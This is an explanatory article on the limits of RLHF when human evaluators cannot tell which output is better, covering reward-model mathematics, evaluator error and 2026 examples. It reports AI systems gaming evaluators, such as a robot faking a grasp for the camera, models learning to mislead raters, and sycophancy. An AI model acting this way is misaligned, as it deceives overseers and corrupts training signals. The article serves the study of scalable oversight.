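# Limits of RLHF when human evaluators cannot judge which output is better

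## How RLHF turns human comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and scores new outputs, and the developers then train the original model to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers first used the method at scale on simulated robots and video games, then on text summaries, and OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. RLHF suits tasks where people can recognize a good result but nobody can write a formula for one, though there are some outputs whose quality people can't judge.

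*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives an example of two outputs that people can compare. Both are summaries, by different models, of a short Reddit post in which a young man asks for advice before his first ever date. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and he is nervous and wonders what to bring. One summary mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. The other leaves out that they have met, but includes the cycling, the nerves and the fact that this is his first date. An evaluator (the person who compares or rates a model's outputs) can read the post and both summaries in about a minute and check every detail. Two evaluators might still disagree about which summary is better, but both could judge from the post rather than guess.

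*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) prints two summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* side by side. One covers the 2008 election, the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid on Osama bin Laden. The other starts with Obama's doubts about the government as a student, moves on to a voter drive before the 1992 election, and then introduces a woman called Laura whose breast cancer has spread to her bones. An evaluator who hasn't read the book can see that one summary is more coherent, but can't tell whether Laura is in the book or, if she is, whether she matters enough to belong in a summary. Writing or judging such a summary requires reading the whole book, and Wu and colleagues estimate that data collected this way costs more than 50 times as much per data point as data from their own method, which breaks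 the book into pieces.

### From two outputs to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the method to modern neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and usually took three to five seconds per pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

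Developers of language models kept this design but added a stage before it, in which they train the model to imitate answers written by people. This gives them a reasonable starting model. They then sample two outputs from it for the same prompt, and an evaluator compares them by choosing the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, used about 40 contractors for this work. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, which sped up the work because one ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons.

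The next step is to fit the reward model. Developers usually take a copy of the starting model and change its last layer, so that it no longer predicts words but returns one number, r, for a prompt and an output. To connect that number with people's choices they need an assumption about how choices come about, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores:

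P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If two outputs have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding ten points to the score of every output for a prompt doesn't change them. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers set the zero point by convention.

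Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss:

loss = −average of log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen output two points above the rejected one, the loss for that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen output two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the evaluator's order. The formula's only information about quality is which output the evaluator chose, so if the evaluator picked the worse output, the reward model still gets a lower loss for agreeing. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some human error by assuming that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. That assumption covers slips of attention, but not an evaluator who is reliably wrong about a certain kind of output.

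In the last step developers train the policy, which is the usual name for the model being trained. It starts as a copy of the starting model, writes outputs to new prompts, receives the reward model's score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score well. No person looks at these outputs. The InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts at this stage without any human labels. The policy's objective is to maximise

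average of r(prompt, output) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. The number β sets the weight of this penalty.

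Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Ouyang and colleagues add the penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better output.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this objective. The ideal policy multiplies the probability that the starting model gave an output by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, an output that scores one point higher than another becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to it than before, whether or not it deserved the higher score. From the same solution, Rafailov and colleagues derive direct preference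 optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the same comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, so an evaluator's mistake still reaches the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places both methods in a wider family called preference fine-tuning.

RLHF works very well when measured by evaluators' preferences. In the Reddit experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

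These results measure preference, though, which the models were also trained to optimise. The same paper reports a more informative figure for tasks such as summarising a given text, where the output should contain only information from the text. On these tasks, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An evaluator can check such output against the text, much as with the post about the beach.

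### True quality, the verdict and the score

RLHF involves three distinct quantities. True quality is how good an output is by the developer's standard, whether or not an evaluator can see it. The evaluator's verdict is the choice recorded in the comparison data. The reward model's score is a prediction of evaluators' verdicts, and the policy learns to increase this score.

Developers can measure how well the score matches the verdict by testing the reward model on comparisons held back from training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, and those of the contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. More comparisons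 and larger models can narrow the remaining gap between score and verdict.

How well the verdict matches true quality is much harder to measure, because it requires a way to judge quality that doesn't depend on the same evaluators. Stiennon and colleagues relied on their own judgement of how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary, and hired evaluators because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. An earlier project on the same task had produced summaries that its evaluators rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their evaluators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. In the end, evaluators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the evaluators understood the task.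 It is weaker evidence that they and the researchers weren't all missing the same errors, although a short Reddit post probably leaves little room for such errors.

The InstructGPT project shows that evaluators' judgments can differ from true quality even when they follow their instructions exactly. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluation, they told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, because that was what the team really cared about. The contractors also had not written the prompts, so they had to infer from the text alone what a user wanted.

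### Is judging easier than producing?

RLHF assumes that people can judge work they could not do themselves. Christiano and colleagues present this as one of the method's main advantages, because it can be used for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Their best-known example is a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. Steering its joints through the movement would be hard, but anyone can say which of two clips looks more like a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post accompanying the paper, the robot learned from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour to make. A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

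Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explicitly assumed that for many of the tasks people want done, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean needing less labour or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notions of difficulty in computer science. If the assumption holds, RLHF can train models to do tasks that people can't do themselves, because people only have to judge the result and the training algorithm works out which actions led to it.

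They also noted an exception for yes-or-no answers, which are as hard to judge as the question is to answer. Their remedy is to ask for an explanation too, since checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one. This works if the evaluator can tell a sound explanation from one that merely sounds right.

Even where the assumption holds and judging an output is easier than producing it, judging can still be too hard. Judging a book summary is only a little easier than writing one, because both require reading the book, which is most of the work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a fundamental limit that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time.

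Researchers had already worried about how much time careful human evaluation takes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot trains on quicker checks, such as whether the owner looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both. The paper called the general problem scalable oversight, a term that now covers methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the model is more capable than its supervisor.

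OpenAI's 2017 post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators judged it from a camera image. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and evaluators chose this behavior. A reward model that scored the trick highly was predicting their choices correctly, so a more accurate reward model would not have helped. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let evaluators judge depth.

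It is usually easy to judge whether a hand is holding something, but the evaluators failed because of what the camera showed them. The fix was simple because the researchers could see what had gone wrong and knew what information was missing. OpenAI concluded more generally in the same post that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct.

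### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

People now judge a smaller share of what models produce in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the current methods. In mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as an answer key or a test suite. Creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks with many steps mostly lack such a check, so developers use reward models trained on human choices, written scoring guides, and AI judges, which are models that evaluate outputs in place of people. The survey attributes the shift partly to the increasing time people need to follow long chains of reasoning, and partly to the difficulty of expert-level tasks, where evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors at all.

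An AI judge still depends on human judgement, because its criteria usually come from people. Yang and colleagues describe both reward models and judges as proxies for what the developers want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to hand most oversight to cheap judges, because careful human oversight costs too much to apply to every action. It warns that these judges will be less accurate than expensive ones and typically weaker than the models they oversee.

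## What a comparison conveys when the evaluator is unsure or mistaken

An evaluator who can't tell which of two outputs is better may still pick one, and the reward model learns from that pick as it does from any other. The effect on the reward depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, favour no particular kind of output, so they average out with enough labels. But if evaluators mistakenly favour the same kind of output each time, such as the better-written one, the reward model learns that preference, and more labels only reinforce it.

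### Random error costs labels

Suppose evaluators pick the better of two outputs with probability p. Count each pick of the better output as +1 and each pick of the worse one as −1. The average is then 2p − 1 in the long run, which is 0.5 if evaluators are right 75% of the time and 0.1 if they are right 55% of the time. With n labels, chance moves the average up or down by roughly 1/√n. The better output's lead stands out only if 2p − 1 is clearly larger than that, so the number of labels needed grows as

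1/(2p − 1)²

If "clearly larger" means twice as large, developers need 16 labels at 75% and 400 at 55%, or 25 times as many. The rule slightly overstates how much the votes scatter at 75%, and an exact calculation gives a ratio of about 33. At 51% they need 10,000 labels, and at 50% no number is enough.

Nobody collects 400 labels for every pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each output in typical RLHF data appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to combine evidence from many similar pairs, and the rule then applies to the pattern they share, for example that code which handles empty input beats code which crashes on it.

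Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same cost for a whole training run. They assume that a fixed share ε of the labels, below one half, has been flipped at random, and that developers know this share. They then correct the DPO loss for it. The corrected loss takes the loss for the recorded choice with weight 1 − ε, subtracts the loss for the opposite choice with weight ε, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. On average this equals the loss on clean labels. For a simplified type of policy, they prove that the remaining error is at most proportional to

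(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping this bound constant as ε rises takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is the earlier rule with ε = 1 − p. The division by 1 − 2ε shows where the cost comes from. With 45% of labels flipped, it multiplies every term by ten, including the noise.

Random flips do limited damage even without correction. If an output would win a comparison with probability P, it wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)P once a share ε of the choices is flipped. As long as ε is below one half, this probability still rises with P, so an output that was ahead stays ahead, but its lead shrinks. With 20% of choices flipped, an output with a two-point lead in reward wins 73% of comparisons instead of 88%, which the reward model fits as a lead of about one point. A four-point lead shrinks to 1.3 points, and no lead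 can appear larger than 1.4 points.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly, since developers mainly want to identify the better one. This is true when developers sample several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. In RLHF training, however, the size of the lead also matters, because a smaller lead moves the policy less. With the penalty weight β at 0.5, shrinking a two-point lead to one point reduces the increase in the better output's probability, relative to the other output's, from about 55-fold to 7-fold. The policy still moves in the right direction, and developers can offset part of this reduction by lowering β.

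A constant error rate is a simplification, because people make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality. Sun and colleagues therefore let the chance of a correct label rise with the quality gap, from 50% for a tie towards 100%. In one example, the quality of both outputs follows a normal distribution, and evaluators of a given ability label 67.5% of pairs correctly. With ten times the variance in quality, the same evaluators label 84.3% correctly. Developers can get better labels by finding better evaluators or by showing them outputs that differ more in quality. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing outputs written for different prompts, which tend to differ more. Their model does not cover evaluators who do worse than chance.

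### Systematic error survives any number of labels

Suppose an evaluator compares two answers to the same question. One is correct but plainly written, and the other is wrong but polished, meaning it has surface features that attract evaluators. On an easy task, the evaluator can check the answers and gives correctness a weight of 2 and polish a weight of 0.5. The correct answer then scores 1.5 points higher and, by the Bradley-Terry formula, wins 82% of comparisons.

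On a hard task, the evaluator cares about correctness just as much but can barely detect it, so its weight in the choice falls to 0.1. Polish is as visible as before and keeps its weight of 0.5. The correct answer is now 0.4 points behind and wins 40% of the time.

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer. The table gives the chance that the majority picks the correct answer, assuming the evaluators decide independently.

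| Number of evaluators | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 40% |
| 11 | 63% | 25% |
| 101 | 84% | 2% |

Voting amplifies whatever tendency the individual evaluators have. On the easy task, a majority of 11 would be right about 99% of the time.

Collecting more comparisons for the reward model has the same effect. As the data grow, its estimate settles on a 0.4-point lead for the wrong answer. With β at 0.5, the policy's odds of giving the wrong answer rather than the correct one are about 2.2 times the starting model's. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same evaluators made those choices.

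*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this point for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The paper sets aside small samples and limited models, and studies the reward that would best fit the choices of the whole population of evaluators. If those evaluators favour answers that affirm a user's stance, that reward is higher for agreement. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly argues that a larger dataset gives developers a better picture of the prompts and outputs but is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in the preferences themselves.

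The same evaluator can make both systematic and random errors on the hard task. If the two answers are equally polished, they differ only in correctness, and the evaluator picks the correct one 52.5% of the time. More labels help here, but developers need about 230 times as many as for an equally polished pair on the easy task. Showing evaluators only equally polished pairs would therefore replace a systematic error with a random one that takes many labels to average out, and developers would first have to know which feature is misleading the evaluators.

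### What ideal comparisons would reveal

The standard theoretical result about RLHF is that unlimited comparisons determine the return up to an added constant, where the return is the total reward for a whole output or sequence of actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The result assumes an evaluator who sees everything the model did, which is often untrue in practice, and whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with true quality as the score.

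*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparisons can determine returns up to an added constant. With unlimited data, developers know exactly how often each output beats each other output. The sigmoid function is invertible, so a win rate of 88% can only mean a lead of two points. Developers can then set one output's return to zero and calculate all the others. The constant remains unknown, but adding the same number to every return doesn't change which policy is best.

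Comparisons can show how much better one output is than another if the evaluator makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them as the gap widens. An evaluator who never erred would choose the better output every time, whether it was ahead by 0.1 points or by 10, so the comparisons would show only the order. As Skalse and colleagues explain, the order isn't always enough. Suppose three results are worth 0, 1 and 10, and a policy has to choose between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the best result were worth only 1.5, the order would be the same, but the gamble would be worth 0.75 on average, less than the certain 1.

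Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and they doubt that real people choose in exactly this way. Lang and colleagues call the assumption false in practice, but because they consider it optimistic, they expect real problems to be at least as bad as those in their model.

In the hard-task example, the evaluator's choices follow the formula perfectly, so unlimited data would recover the 0.4-point deficit exactly. The theorem guarantees that developers can recover the score behind the choices, but it assumes that this score is true quality.

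Under the assumption, as Sun and colleagues spell it out, each evaluator sees the true quality of an output plus a personal bias, and the difference between the biases for two outputs varies around zero. If the weights from the easy task represent true quality, the correct answer is 1.5 points ahead, but evaluators on the hard task see it as 0.4 points behind. Their bias on this pair averages −1.9 points, and averaging more judgments does not bring it to zero. The weaker condition, that evaluators are never worse than a coin flip, also fails.

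### When developers assume the wrong kind of evaluator

Researchers use the term misspecification for a wrong assumption about how people make choices. Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what a person does rather than from comparisons, so it applies to RLHF only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they take better actions more often, following a formula in the same family as Bradley-Terry.

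Some wrong assumptions are harmless. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any mistake about how noisy a person's choices are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. This matches the case of random flips, where assuming the wrong noise level changes the size of the rewards but not their order.

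Mistakes about how a person weighs the future, or about what their actions lead to, are much more serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that none of the standard models is robust to an error in either, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity* extends this to arbitrarily small errors for a wide class of models. An evaluator who can't see that an answer is wrong makes a similar mistake about what relying on it would lead to.

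These are worst-case results, and small mistakes may do less harm in practice. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. In the pessimistic one, a person behaves almost exactly as the developers assume, yet the inferred reward is badly wrong. The researchers construct this case by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, and such a match is unlikely to happen by accident.

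The optimistic result adds a smoothness condition. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive to someone, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected error in the reward is then at most proportional to the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour. In simulations and in a lunar landing game with human players, small divergences didn't lead to large errors. But the bound still allows a large error when the divergence is large, as it is when evaluators are assumed to choose correctly 82% of the time and actually do so 40% of the time.

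In some cases, a wrong assumption about how a person chooses does more harm than the person's own irrationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this with simulated people who had various known biases. A learner that knew the bias usually inferred the reward well, while one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality did much worse. The gap between the two learners was far larger than the differences between the biases. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without noticing one further away. The learner that assumed ordinary foresight concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

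*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys a poor brand of peanuts because they overlooked a better one, a robot that thinks they saw both will conclude that they prefer the poor brand. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the learner thinks they had, and the learner updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

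To model the evaluator's bias and subtract it, developers need more information than the comparisons provide. In the hard-task example, someone who knew that polish carries a weight of 0.5 could remove it from the reward and keep the small remaining signal about correctness. But the comparisons alone don't show whether that weight is a bias, because they fit two explanations equally well. Either people want polish and hardly care about correctness, or they care a lot about correctness and can't see it. Lang and colleagues cite a general result by Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) showing that, without further assumptions, nobody can infer from a person's behaviour both what they value and how they choose.

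Pooling different evaluators' choices hides more information. A 60–40 vote for the wrong answer could come from ten people who are all unsure, or from six who are misled by its polish and four experts who never are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify such a mix of evaluators. Identifying it requires rankings of at least three outputs.

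### Agreement does not show accuracy

True quality is hard to observe, so developers usually report how often evaluators agree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. In 2022, the team also hired a second group without a screening test, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time.

Agreement hasn't been much higher on harder material. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues asked 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI models. At least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Coin flips would give 50% and 25%. Agreement was highest in law and in science and technology, and lowest in the arts. The researchers deliberately made the task harder by removing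 reports with evident factual errors and keeping the two best for each question, so these figures mostly reflect close calls.

Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. As a bound on predicting the experts' choices this is reasonable, but it says little about how often the experts were right. If every evaluator is right with probability p and they decide independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

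agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 71.4% is equally consistent with evaluators who are right 83% of the time and evaluators who are right 17% of the time. Lv and colleagues settled each pair by majority vote. With three independent evaluators, the majority would be right 92% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. It is implausible that these experts were wrong on most pairs, but most of them could be wrong on particular kinds of pairs, and an average over thousands of pairs can conceal this danger.

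In the example with the two answers, evaluators agree 70% of the time on the easy task and 52% on the hard one, so the drop in agreement warns developers of a problem. If polish had a weight of 1.6 on the hard task instead of 0.5, evaluators would be right only 18% of the time, but their errors would be more systematic, so agreement would return to 70% and developers would lose that warning.

Disagreement is still a good way to find difficult pairs that need more labels or better evaluators, though it can't identify pairs on which everyone makes the same mistake. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. AI judges matched the human verdict much better where people agreed, and the paper proposes using disagreement to measure an item's difficulty.

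High agreement between AI judges needs the same caution. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, compared human and AI judgments on 300 pairs. People agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, and AI judges did so more than 90% of the time. The paper concludes that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences, and the AI judges' agreement with people, which was as high as 90%, supports this. But agreement doesn't show that the preferred answers were correct, and AI judges that learned from similar data could easily share the same blind spots.

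Measuring evaluators' accuracy requires gold labels, which are trusted verdicts from an answer key, a complete set of tests, or experts working without time limits. A few hundred labels would be enough to distinguish evaluators who are right 83% of the time from those who are right 17% of the time, provided the labels cover the kinds of task that evaluators are likely to get wrong.

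## When evaluators can no longer tell which output is better

How often evaluators pick the better output depends on the task, their expertise and how much time they have. A chemist with several hours may reliably choose the better of two answers about a reaction, while a contractor with three minutes does little better than chance on the same pair. So there is no single level of model capability at which people stop being able to judge. The same evaluators can be unable to judge a model's answers about number theory but easily judge its answers about cooking. Developers can also change how capable a model must be before evaluators fail, by hiring different people or paying for more hours.

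Five conditions commonly push evaluators towards guessing even when they can see the whole output. These conditions are distinct from partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what the model did.

### Too little time

The reading test *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a time limit can reduce accuracy. It consists of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The questions require a proper reading of the text but no special knowledge. Readers without a tight limit answered 93.5% of them correctly, while people who had time only to skim and search could answer about half.

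In RLHF the limit usually comes from the budget. Reading a text of that length takes about 20 minutes, so 50,000 comparisons that each require one would take almost 17,000 hours. Cutting the time per comparison gives developers more labels for the same money, but this can be a bad bargain. When errors are random and each label takes t minutes and is right with probability p, the total time needed grows as

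t/(2p − 1)²

Suppose evaluators are right 55% of the time after three minutes and 90% of the time after twenty. The formula gives 300 for the quick judgements and about 31 for the slow ones, so the quick ones take almost ten times as much evaluator time to provide the same evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three to ten minutes per output and accepted many wrong answers.

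### Too little expertise

Extra time helps much less when the evaluator lacks the background. The best-known evidence comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to look up. Other specialists in the same subject answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts, who had or were working towards doctorates in other subjects, answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use any website, though not AI assistants.

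GPQA scores can be roughly converted into accuracy on comparisons by assuming that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options. A non-expert who scores 34% would then know 12% of the answers, and a specialist who scores 65% would know 53%. Shown one correct and one wrong answer, the non-expert would pick the correct one 56% of the time and the specialist 77%. Developers would need about 20 times as many labels from non-experts as from specialists to make up for the lower accuracy. But the wrong options in GPQA are meant to look plausible, so real guesses may lean towards particular wrong answers, and then extra labels wouldn't make up the difference.

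The questions are harder for non-experts than ordinary questions in the same subjects, because the writers earned bonuses for questions that non-experts got wrong. GPQA is now outdated as a test of AI models. GPT-4 scored 39% in the original paper, and in September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 had outscored experts on the hardest part of the set. The non-experts' score is still useful because it describes people. A non-expert who rates answers from an expert-level model is in much the same position as the non-experts in this study.

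Even most specialists are effectively non-experts on problems at the edge of research. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, gave AI models ten research problems in mathematics contributed by leading specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review, and for some problems only a few people have the right expertise.

### Outputs too long to check closely

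Checking takes longer as outputs grow, even when each part is simple. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people to fact-check single sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web and checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, checking a 40-sentence answer would take about an hour and a half, and comparing two such answers would take more than three hours. Even on single sentences, the raters were right only 75.1% of the time.

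Evaluators are also more likely to make a mistake when the output is longer. Suppose an evaluator judges each step of a proof correctly 99% of the time. The chance of getting every step right is 90% for a proof of ten steps, 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300. Missing one false step can ruin the evaluation of a whole proof, whereas a missed mistake in an essay may hardly matter.

Some outputs are now so long that checking them is a project in itself. In October 2026 OpenAI said a model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof is 1,147 pages long. OpenAI has given it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

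### Quality that shows only after someone does the work

Even when a research proposal is short and clear, an expert may be unable to tell whether the idea will work. Si and colleagues tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers an idea written by either another expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing which ideas came from the model. Si and colleagues could compare these scores with earlier ones from reviewers who had read only the proposals.

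The model's ideas lost much more than the human ones on all four ratings. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in the average scores, on a ten-point scale:

| Rating | Model's ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers who read only the proposals expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the human ideas, scoring them 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13. A reward model trained on the first set of ratings would have learned to prefer the model's ideas, and asking more experts to read the proposals would probably have produced the same preference.

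That reversal doesn't prove that the human ideas were better, because the sample is small and the human lead after execution is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. There is stronger evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, since their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on every rating. Reviewers may well be stricter once they can see results, but that would affect both groups of ideas.

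These reviewers were experts and the proposals were short enough to read closely, but the reviewers did not have the experimental results. More expertise or reading time would not have solved that problem. Getting results for both ideas in a comparison takes over 200 hours of expert work, whereas the contractors who compared clips of simulated robots needed a few seconds per comparison.

### Differences too small to see

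Evaluators make more mistakes as two outputs get closer in quality. In a simple model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, an evaluator perceives the quality of each output with some random noise and picks whichever seems better. If the true difference in quality is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the evaluator is right 92% of the time. This accuracy falls to 76% when the difference equals the standard deviation, and to 53% when it is a tenth of the standard deviation.

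*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in comparisons of chatbots. People and GPT-4, acting as a judge, picked the same winner about 70% of the time when two chatbots were of similar strength, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much stronger. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, but they show that verdicts become less stable as the gap closes.

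RLHF tends to produce pairs of similar outputs, since both usually come from the same model and answer the same prompt. If the outputs are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm. The mistake is more dangerous when they look almost equally good but aren't. For example, two proofs can be identical except for one minus sign that makes one of them invalid.

### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

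A sign error of this kind turned up in October 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased internal model. They form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

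OpenAI withdrew three preprints the day after it released 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes that ranged from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation.

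About 42% of the main results (not of the manuscripts) come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no such proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a different estimate, from an OpenAI representative, that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.

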